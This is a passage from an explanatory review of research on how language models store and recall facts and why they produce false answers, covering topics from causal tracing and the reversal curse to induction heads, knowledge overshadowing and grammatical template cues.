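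Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between the tracing results and how well edits worked. In the standard editing task, the choice of layer alone accounted for about 95% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing results added next to nothing. They also tried other versions of the task, some designed to resemble causal tracing more closely, but even in the most favourable one, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. Edits to early layers worked well even for facts whose tracing effect peaked elsewhere.

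This is probably because all layers add to the same vector, the residual stream. If an edit makes one layer push strongly enough towards "Rome", it can outweigh the contributions towards "Paris", whichever layers they come from. A successful edit shows that a layer can change the answer, but not that the old fact was stored there. Causal tracing may still identify vectors that carry the answer in normal operation, but the editing results refute the claim, still common in surveys, that locating facts is what makes editing them possible.

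### Adding up partial answers

If several parts of a model push towards an answer, they don't each have to know the whole fact. Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda argued in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that factual recall is additive. They studied the model Pythia-2.8B on prompts covering ten relations, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the final vector is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP layer directly added to the score of any token. They found four kinds of contribution:

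- Some heads respond to the subject and raise many of its attributes, whatever the question. For the Colosseum, these include "Rome" and "Italy".
- Some heads respond to the relation and raise many possible answers, whatever the subject. For "country", these include "Italy", "France" and "Spain".
- Mixed heads use both and favour the right answer more specifically.
- MLP layers at the last position mostly raise answers that fit the relation.

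"Italy" scores highest because it is the only word supported from both sides. A calculation for Peru, using invented scores, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "Lima", ten other capitals and "Spanish".

| | Lima | Each other capital | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added because of "Peru" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Added because of "capital" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total score | 8 | 4 | 4 |
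| Probability | 83% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The two contributions, neither of which could have singled out "Lima" alone, together make it about 55 times as likely as any other word, because softmax turns sums of scores into products.

Now suppose the subject is much less familiar, so its name adds only 0.5 where "Peru" added 4. The right capital scores 4.5, each of the ten wrong ones still scores 4, and "Spanish" scores 0.5. The right capital's probability falls to 14%, and the wrong ones together get 86%. The model still answers with a capital more than 99% of the time, but usually a wrong one.

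This is a simple explanation for wrong answers that belong to the right category, such as the three wrong dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday. The relation appears in millions of sentences, so a model learns it thoroughly, while its support for a particular subject may be weak or absent. The explanation also fits Ruscio and Thompson's finding that right answers mostly lacked support rather than losing narrowly to one close rival. But Chughtai and colleagues studied how models reach correct answers, so applying their account to errors is an inference. Testing it directly would require breaking down the scores behind many wrong answers in the same way.

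### Facts spread over readable neurons

Chughtai and colleagues worked mostly with whole heads and layers. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, traced facts to individual neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026). They addressed three reasons researchers had given up on studying individual neurons: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept can change from layer to layer, and a fact seems to involve many neurons.

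Shone and Dunlap's main change was to look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They read a neuron's output vector as words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic describes as a way of reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. The J-lens averages many such tables to estimate which words a vector in the middle of the network will make more likely later on. Shone and Dunlap then checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

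One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It helps the model write "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate the neuron seem unrelated, and an automatic description of them doesn't mention "John", even though the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases.

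The neuron is also easy to misread because of its sign. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that is open or nearly closed. This neuron's gate opens only when the other number is negative, so the neuron always adds the opposite of its fixed vector, and that opposite vector points towards "John".

Their results answer the first two objections fairly well. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a push towards "John" in one layer would mean much the same in another. This helps explain why adding up contributions from different layers works as well as it does.

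On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model arrives at it. In the Peru example, these would be neurons for concepts like South America, capitals and Lima.

The 1% figure measures what a neuron adds on one occasion, and the same neuron can contribute to more than one fact. Neuron 2760 contributes to at least two facts that have only the word "John" in common, so switching it off to weaken one would probably weaken the other. If many neurons in several layers support a fact, it may have no single location, which could explain why Hase and colleagues found no special layer for editing.

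It also makes facts hard to delete. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore become unable to state a fact when asked, even though much of the fact stays in its weights.

### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

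The same thing happens when no one is trying to make a model forget. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) compared what models store with what they can recall on demand. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to every question.

To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the surrounding text, two in each direction. For example, Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, so a question could ask where Oasis played its first gig or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted a fact as known only if the model was right more than half the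 time on all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. The gap was wider for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited.

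The rules exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes all four. That exaggeration doesn't easily explain why models score so much worse on obscure facts than on popular ones under the same rules. A better explanation is that models store obscure subjects weakly. The original text, about 116 words on average, contains many cues that can each activate a few more relevant neurons, while a short question contains little besides the subject's name.

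These results don't contradict the estimates of storage capacity, because facts in Wikipedia are far better documented than most of what appears in a training set. Smaller models still fail mainly at storage. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answered helped even though the questions needed no reasoning. In models built to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. It also made the models' answers more consistent, which is evidence against the explanation that reasoning merely produces more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues conclude that it mostly helps models retrieve what they have already stored. Parallel work by Zorik Gekhman and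 colleagues suggests two reasons: extra tokens allow extra computation, and writing down related facts first makes the answer easier to retrieve. Even with reasoning, the best models did not know 11% to 12% of the facts.

### Facts learned in one direction

Some facts are easy to recall in one direction and hard in the other. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. In one test, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who her son is.

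Such differences might reflect how often each name occurs, so Berglund and colleagues also trained models on invented facts. After training on sentences that gave a description followed by a made-up name, GPT-3 supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. The right answer was no more probable than a random one from the same set.

The key-value formula makes this less surprising. Suppose that a layer stores "Peru → Lima" in the simplest way, with one key k for Peru and one value v for Lima:

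W = v kᵀ

Given Peru, the layer computes Wk = v (k · k), a multiple of Lima's vector. Given Lima, it computes Wv = v (k · v), which is close to zero because two unrelated vectors in a large space are almost perpendicular. Even when it isn't zero, the result is a multiple of Lima's vector, not Peru's. To recall Peru from Lima, the layer needs the matrix k vᵀ, which the model has to learn separately. Next-token training on "Peru's capital is Lima" doesn't teach it this matrix, because the model never has to predict "Peru" after "Lima" in that sentence. Models do know that Lima is the capital of Peru, but mainly because plenty of other text mentions Lima before Peru.

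The effect is much smaller in more recent models for facts from real text. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the 13 models that did no worse on reversed questions. A model has many chances to see real facts in both orders, so we can't infer from these figures whether GPT-5 would do better than GPT-3 on a fact that appears in only one order.

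The disadvantage disappeared when Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers. For nine models, the reversed questions were even easier than the direct ones. The researchers take this to mean that models have learned the association in both directions and only struggle to produce it in one. A simpler possible explanation is that the models use only the original direction. Once "Oasis" appears among the choices, a model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches the question. Reasoning may help in the same way, because a model can write down candidates and check each of them.

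### Questions with two steps

Answering "What is the capital of the country where Machu Picchu is?" requires two lookups, from Machu Picchu to Peru and from Peru to Lima. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Peru" first. The word then enters the network at the first layer, and the second lookup is as easy as if the user had asked for the capital of Peru. A model that has to answer immediately must do both lookups in a single pass through its layers.

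The order of the layers makes this difficult. If the vector contains "Peru" only from layer 20 onwards, but the neurons that add Peru's capital are in layers 5 to 15, the vector has already passed the neurons needed for the second lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models retrieved the intermediate answer correctly but higher layers often did not use it. In one of these studies, *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one. In up to 66% of the cases that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This count is generous because they tried many pairs of layers for each question, but it would be hard to explain if the models lacked the needed facts.

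Models sometimes carry out both steps. Arora and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as city to state, and could change the final answer by changing these neurons. In a simpler example from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model outputs the number of legs on the animal that spins webs without first writing "spider".

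A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps if it saw the starting name and the answer together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions where this might have happened. They used questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. When the intermediate answer was a country, the best models combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew. When it was a year, as in the Johansson question, they combined only about 5%.

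Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Pretraining presents a real fact in many contexts, which perhaps makes it available in more layers than brief training afterwards would.

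At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published a test of newer models, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning). Its questions chain facts that rarely occur together, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
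| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Progress has been uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but can't fully rule out hidden reasoning.

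To get the scores for Gemini and Opus 4, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but adding them raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The extra positions let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add layers, so the number of layers can't be the only limit.

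Combining facts is easier when neither depends on the other. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 85.7% of questions that asked for the sum of two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death. It was right only 7.3% of the time when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, which requires one more lookup.

To test Opus 4.5 without requiring recall, Greenblatt put tables with all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question and the tables. The model answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and over 75% of those with four steps. Its difficulty is therefore mostly in recalling one fact from its weights and immediately using it to recall another.

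Smaller models mostly fail to chain facts even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (November 2026) tested this with seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three each said that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, were right about 50% of the time at best, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of this advantage. The same models answered 99.1% to 100% of one-step questions of this kind correctly.

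## How new sentences are assembled from pieces of training text

Even when a model recalls a fact correctly, it often states it in a sentence that appears in no training document. The model assembles the sentence from patterns in the prompt and in many unrelated documents. This lets it write about things nobody has written about before, but it can also cause the model to give one person's birthplace as another's.

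### Copying from earlier in the same text

If a prompt mentions a made-up person called Zorvex Plimley and "Zorvex" appears again a few lines later, a model will very probably continue with "Plimley", although it can't have learned the name in training. It does this with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

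*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together. If each name is one token, the first head copies information about "Zorvex" to the next position, so the vector at "Plimley" also records which token came before it. At the second "Zorvex", the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position that records "Zorvex" as the preceding token, which is "Plimley", and raises that token's score. The rule is that A B … A leads to B, whatever A and B are, so researchers detect induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. Nothing in the training text helps to predict the second copy.

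Olsson and colleagues proposed that a looser version of this rule, which accepts similar tokens as matches, accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Induction heads formed at the same point in training when models suddenly got better at using earlier text. Switching the heads off confirmed their role in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

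*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested three models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The mechanism is less simple in ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes it as more complex in larger models but based on the same principle.

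A model can also copy a meaning without copying the words, so a sentence can be new in its wording while all its content comes from somewhere else. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second group of heads, called concept induction heads, that attend to the end of a word made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and copy the whole concept. Removing these heads from Llama 2 7B made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at copying word for word. When the researchers removed the 32 strongest token-level heads and had the model copy a literary sentence, it wrote a paraphrase, in which "comments to his lines" became "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" became "many times". The results were less clear for Pythia, one of the four models they tested.

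### How associations add up

Induction heads use patterns in the prompt, but most of what a model adds comes from associations in its weights. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measure the association between a cue in the prompt and a piece of output as

association = log [P(output | cue) / P(output)]

This is pointwise mutual information again, but the cue can be any group of tokens in order, even with other words between them. If the cues act independently,

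log P(output | prompt) = log P(output) + association with cue 1 + association with cue 2 + …

As with "Lima", these sums become products, so several weak cues can together produce a confident prediction. The independence assumption can't be exactly true, because "New York" and "born in New York" share words and the formula counts their shared effect twice. Sun and colleagues use the formula to build intuition, and it is good enough to show how a false biography can arise.

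Suppose a model's training text contains thousands of pages about two famous Norwegians (all the people here are invented). The chemist Astrid Holm was born in Bergen and died in Berlin. The explorer Peter Lund was born in Tromsø and died on the Greenland ice. A single page concerns Ida Moen, a chemist who joined an expedition to Greenland, was born in Hamar and died in Oslo. A user asks for a short biography of "Ida Moen, the Norwegian chemist who joined an expedition to Greenland". When the model reaches her birthplace, each cue multiplies the weight of the town it is associated with:

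| Cue | Bergen | Tromsø | Hamar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Norwegian chemist" | × 20 | × 1 | × 1 |
| "expedition to Greenland" | × 1 | × 5 | × 1 |
| "Ida Moen" | × 1 | × 1 | × 3 |
| Probability | 71% | 18% | 11% |

The towns start out equally likely, and the last row divides each weight by the total of 28. Suppose the model writes "Bergen". When it then reaches the place of her death, the expedition is a strong cue for the Greenland ice (× 20), "chemist" is a weaker cue for Berlin (× 5), and her name is a weak cue for Oslo (× 3). "Bergen" is now also a cue, and because it occurs so often in pages about Holm, it triples the weight of Berlin to 15. The ice is still the most likely, with 20 out of 38, or 53%.

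The most likely result is "Ida Moen was born in Bergen and died on the Greenland ice", with a probability of about 38%. The true combination gets about 1%, assuming "Hamar" doesn't affect the words that follow. Each half of the false sentence is true of somebody, but no document combines them. The one page about Moen in the training text did affect the model's prediction, but too weakly to make Hamar the most likely birthplace. If more pages had raised the factor for her name from 3 to 100, Hamar would have had a probability of 80%.

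### How much generated text is new

Whether a text counts as new depends on the length of the sequences one compares. Nearly every pair of words in a model's output occurs somewhere in its training text, while most 50-word sequences do not. Researchers therefore use

novelty at length n = share of n-word sequences in the output that never occur in the training text

and compare the result with human writing. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 with RAVEN, a set of analyses that they applied to GPT-2 and several smaller models. Small-scale structure, such as which words depend on each other grammatically, was less novel than in human text. Whole sentence structures were at least as novel, although the models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

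In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues built an index to search the Pythia models' training corpus for token sequences of any length. Model text was more novel than human text for sequences of up to four tokens, but less novel for longer ones. Larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones.

Even when a model gives every token in a sequence a high probability, it is often not copying its training text word for word. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had Pythia-6.9B continue excerpts from Wikipedia articles on four technical subjects. They collected 4,701 six-token sequences in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 90%. Only 41% of these sequences occurred word for word in the training corpus, with a range from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. About a fifth repeated part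 of the prompt, which is what induction heads would do.

The true share of copies may be higher than 41%, because the search tool split text into tokens differently from the model and could miss exact matches, but some prompts came from the corpus itself, which added matches. Even so, high confidence is poor evidence that a model is copying a document, because many cues that agree can produce the same confidence.

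Exact matching also counts every paraphrase as new. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings instead. For each passage of 50 to 500 tokens written by the small open models SmolLM and SmolLM2, they found the most similar passage in the training corpus. They divided the similarity score by the typical score for human text outside the corpus, so a result of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training data as that human text is.

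When SmolLM continued a human document, it scored about 1, and SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both models produced text closer to their training data when they had no document to continue. When text was compared by meaning, the models drew on training text over much longer stretches than the word-sequence studies had suggested. Post-training made their output more novel, even in tests that kept only answers marked correct.

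One example shows why that last result should be interpreted cautiously. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base version of SmolLM2 said it was not harmful and scored 4.88, meaning its answer was very close to the training text. The post-trained version said gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. The test marked both as correct, although the reference answer was that gum passes through. The second answer was more novel by this measure, but also more misleading. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can mistake hallucination for creativity, and their filter did not fully prevent this.

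### When one cue dominates

In the Moen example, the strongest cues pointed to the wrong people. Sun and colleagues looked for such cues behind real errors. In one case, the model OLMo 7B had to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting from "El". Elvis Crespo would have been right, but the model wrote Elton John, who is English. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John still more likely. John wrote songs for that film, and the word "never" did not cancel the association.

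To find the cues responsible, the researchers took prompts that had led to false answers and repeatedly replaced randomly chosen tokens, looking for the group of tokens whose presence most raised the probability of the same false answer. They then kept only that group, equal to half the prompt's length, filled the gaps with random tokens or text from other models, and counted how often the error returned. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it returned 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for groups found by the best standard method for identifying influential words.

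When GPT-4o was asked to summarize a preprint from its web address, it instead described a far better-known paper, the one that introduced the training method Adam. It mentioned Adam again when given only part of the address, even surrounded by gibberish.

The strength of these cues seems to come from the training text. OLMo's corpus is public, so Sun and colleagues could count how often documents containing a cue also contained the false answer. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the cue reproduced the error.

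Their account also covers cases in which no cue is strong and chance decides, which fits DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday better.

### When common knowledge drowns out rare knowledge

A correlation with the corpus can't show that frequency causes the errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, controlled the frequencies themselves. In one of their data sets, five questions about where an event took place have the answer Dubai, while a sixth, about a different event, has the answer Istanbul. A model that answers "Dubai" to the sixth question has let the common pattern overshadow the rare one, although every training example was correct within this invented world. The researchers measured

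relative error rate = P(common answer | rare question) / P(common answer | common question)

They first trained models from scratch on random tokens arranged in this way, with between 2 and 100 common examples for each rare one. The relative error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of this ratio, so each doubling added about the same amount. It rose the same way with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing words. Larger models also made more of these errors, which they attribute to such models' stronger tendency to generalize. The researchers used the fitted lines to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and were off by 8% on average. The lines can't continue indefinitely, since no probability exceeds 1.

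Shared wording can lead GPT-4o to a wrong answer. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When the prompt still called the cat dead but described the famous thought experiment at greater length, it answered 50%.

The rare cue still has some influence in such cases. Zhang and colleagues ran the model again with the neglected word hidden, and subtracted the new log probabilities from the original ones. This removes what the model would have predicted without that word. On one test, about the dates of invented events, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65% without retraining.

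Frequency does not simply mean fame, however. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) examined wrong answers from ChatGPT and suggested that the wrong name may be better known than the right one, or may often occur together with the subject of the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* provides evidence against the first explanation. Its questions about similar scientists offer two names each. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, for example, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise.

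The result favours the second reason, though fame may still matter when a model has to produce a name itself instead of choosing between two. In the Moen example, too, the model gives the wrong birthplace because "Norwegian chemist" is linked to Bergen, and Holm's fame matters only because it strengthens that link.

### When a model skips a link

Some errors involve a chain of facts rather than a single fact. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (April 2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues treat knowledge as a graph, where each point is a person or thing and each arrow between points is a relation. They built the graphs themselves, so they could check every step a model wrote.

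The first experiment used a graph of ten points connected by arrows. Each prompt listed some of the arrows, and the model had to give a route that used only those. Early in training, the models often gave routes that existed in the full graph but used arrows missing from the prompt. The researchers call this path reuse. It mostly faded with more training, but it persisted when the models were trained on only 0.1% of the possible examples. A chatbot may be making a similar error when it answers from memory even though a document in the prompt contradicts that answer.

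The second experiment had no lists in the prompt, so the models had to memorize a graph of 1,000 points from example routes. With more training, they eventually produced fewer valid routes. On one graph divided into 100 clusters, 97.0% of the routes were valid at the seventh pass through the data, but only 83.1% at the 49th. The models had begun to skip intermediate points, most often going to a point three steps away as if an arrow led there directly. Dai and colleagues call this path compression. On a graph with only ten well-connected clusters, the share of valid routes barely fell, from 99.9% to 99.7% between the same two passes.

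Their explanation is that a model learns which names occur near each other as well as which come next. In its simplest form,

P(next) = λ₁ × P(one step away) + λ₂ × P(two steps away)

Suppose David has arrows to ten people, four of whom have an arrow only to Scott. With λ₁ = 0.7 and λ₂ = 0.3, each of the ten gets a probability of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, if none can also be reached in two steps. Scott gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which makes him the most likely next name even though David has no arrow to him. The researchers assume this mixture rather than deriving it from the models' weights, but it predicts the kind of jump they observed.

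To bring the experiment closer to ordinary language, Dai and colleagues turned a graph of 500 people into stories. They assigned relations such as friend or coworker to the arrows, and had a Gemini model write a story of about 80 words for each route. They trained Qwen3-style models with 6 to 24 layers on these stories, gave them a person's name to start from, and compared the order of names in the new stories with the graph. They tracked

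uncompressed ratio = length of the model's route / length of the true route

This ratio peaked early in training and then settled at a lower level, even though the loss stayed low. Adding layers did not prevent the decline. A small model trained on real documents showed a similar decline.

The story results are weaker evidence than the graph results that models produce false statements. A story that leaves out an acquaintance may just be shorter, but an arrow that isn't in the graph is always an error. The damage in the graph experiments also came after dozens of passes through the same data. Large models are trained on most web pages far fewer times, so path compression should mainly affect heavily repeated material. Later training repaired part of the damage, and worked best when it directly rewarded valid steps.

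### The "stochastic parrot" dispute

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) became the best-known name for this critical view. It describes the Moen biography well. The model favors Bergen because of which words go together, and would do so wherever Moen had been born. The answer about the dead cat also looks like a familiar phrase repeated where it doesn't apply.

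Critics of the comparison reply that models do more than stitch stored sequences together. An induction head applies a general rule to tokens that never occurred together in training, and Feucht and colleagues found that concept induction heads represent a word's meaning in much the same way across languages. Defenders can answer that these representations still come only from text, and that meaning requires a connection to the world or an intention to communicate. Experiments on attention heads can't settle what meaning requires, but they are evidence against the narrower claim that models only rearrange strings they have seen.

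The process that produced the false sentence about Moen also produces true sentences that nobody has written before. In 2026, AI systems that write one token at a time proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. We therefore can't determine what a model can do just from the fact that it recombines what it learned from text.

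## When the form of a question decides the answer

In the invented biography of Ida Moen, associations with words such as "chemist" produced the wrong birthplace. The grammar of a prompt can also act as a cue. The answer to nearly every question built like "Where is Paris located?" is a place, so a model can predict the kind of answer from the sentence pattern alone. That prediction is wrong when a question with the same pattern needs a different kind of answer.

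### Templates and subject areas

A template is a sequence of grammatical categories. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle, and so does "Whereabouts is Oslo situated?" Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call a template spuriously tied to a subject area if it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

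P(template | subject area) ≫ P(template)

Suppose 5% of all training questions concern geography, and a template occurs in 30% of those but in only 2% of all questions. Then

P(geography | template) = 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 75%

A model that infers "geography" from the template alone is right three times out of four. This habit is useful, and people also know to answer "Where is Zorvex located?" with a place, even if they don't know what Zorvex is. The habit causes errors only when the template conflicts with the meaning of the words and the model follows the template.

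Ordinary test questions can't reveal this, because the template and the meaning lead to the same answer. An experiment has to separate the two, either by rewording a question without changing its meaning or by making a small edit that changes the meaning. A model that works from the meaning should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second, while a model that relies on familiar wording tends to fail both tests. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both tests to distinguish memorized answers from reasoned ones.

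### Teaching models to rely on a template

Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which they controlled the link between template and subject. They took pairs of names, such as Paris and France, from a database based on Wikipedia and gave each relation (country, occupation, genre and so on) its own template. They kept the sentences vague so that no single word would reveal the subject area. The set contained 21,606 examples covering 10,225 subjects and 17 relations. They used it to further train OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

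They then tested whether the models could still supply the second name when the wording changed. Each test used either the relation's own template or one from another subject area. The table gives the share of correct names for the post-trained models, with ranges across the three model sizes. The examples are versions of the "country" sentence.

| Wording | Example | Own template | Borrowed template |
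| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Nonsense that keeps the template | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13–24% | 24–27% |
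| Paraphrase that breaks the template | "a fundamental association exists between" | 53–84% | 44–63% |

Borrowing a template roughly halved accuracy on the training wording, and larger models were no better protected. Base models gave similar results.

Many of the wrong answers make sense, however. One template, borrowed from the relation that states what kind of thing something is, led a model to answer "province" instead of "Spain" for Catalonia. The sentences were so vague that their grammatical pattern was almost the only sign of which relation to complete, and training had rewarded the models for using it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a grammatical pattern as a cue and use it to choose between several reasonable answers. It is weaker evidence that a pattern overrides a meaning that the words state clearly.

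The antonyms are also weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem, because "lack a superficial detachment" is close to a double negative and a careful reader might still answer "France".

The nonsense sentences suggest that grammar alone doesn't decide the answer. Shaib and colleagues illustrate the problem with "Where is Paris undefined?" and with "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model still replied "France". But in the systematic test, nonsense in the relation's own template produced the trained name at most 24% of the time, no better than nonsense in a borrowed template. The template seems to affect the answer only when the words in it are roughly plausible.

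### The test on released models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models trained by other organizations. They used FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by inserting content into fixed templates. One of its tasks asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B was right 85% of the time with templates classed as belonging to the subject area and 48% with the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o-mini from 100% to 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o fell from 44% to 21%, but Llama 4 fell only from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues suspect that Llama 4 had memorized the answers to that task.

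These gaps are hard to interpret because of how the researchers sorted the templates. They could not see which templates were in each model's training data, so they counted a template as belonging to the subject area if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as outside it if the model answered wrongly. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym too, whatever the reason, so some gap would appear even in a model with no special link between grammar and subject. Some groups also seem to have been tiny, since Llama 4's four scores on the tweet task for templates counted as belonging to the subject area are 33%, 67%, 83% and 50%, all multiples of one sixth.

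Shaib and colleagues also acknowledge that only OLMo 2 is known to have trained on these data. They did not test reasoning models.

Individual answers sometimes reveal more than the averages. GPT-4o-mini was given a tweet about plans to do some art and play The Sims and was asked, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" It answered "positive", which would have been correct without the "not".

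### When the familiar answer beats the prompt

Content can mislead a model in the same way as grammar. In July 2026, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* described a user asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, but the user has to drive to get the car washed.

The study's everyday test contains 500 questions of this kind, each with two options. The tempting option matches a common association, and the right one satisfies a condition in the prompt. For example, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the tempting option in 3.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 36.4%. Since the researchers designed the questions as traps, these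 rates don't estimate how often such errors occur in normal use.

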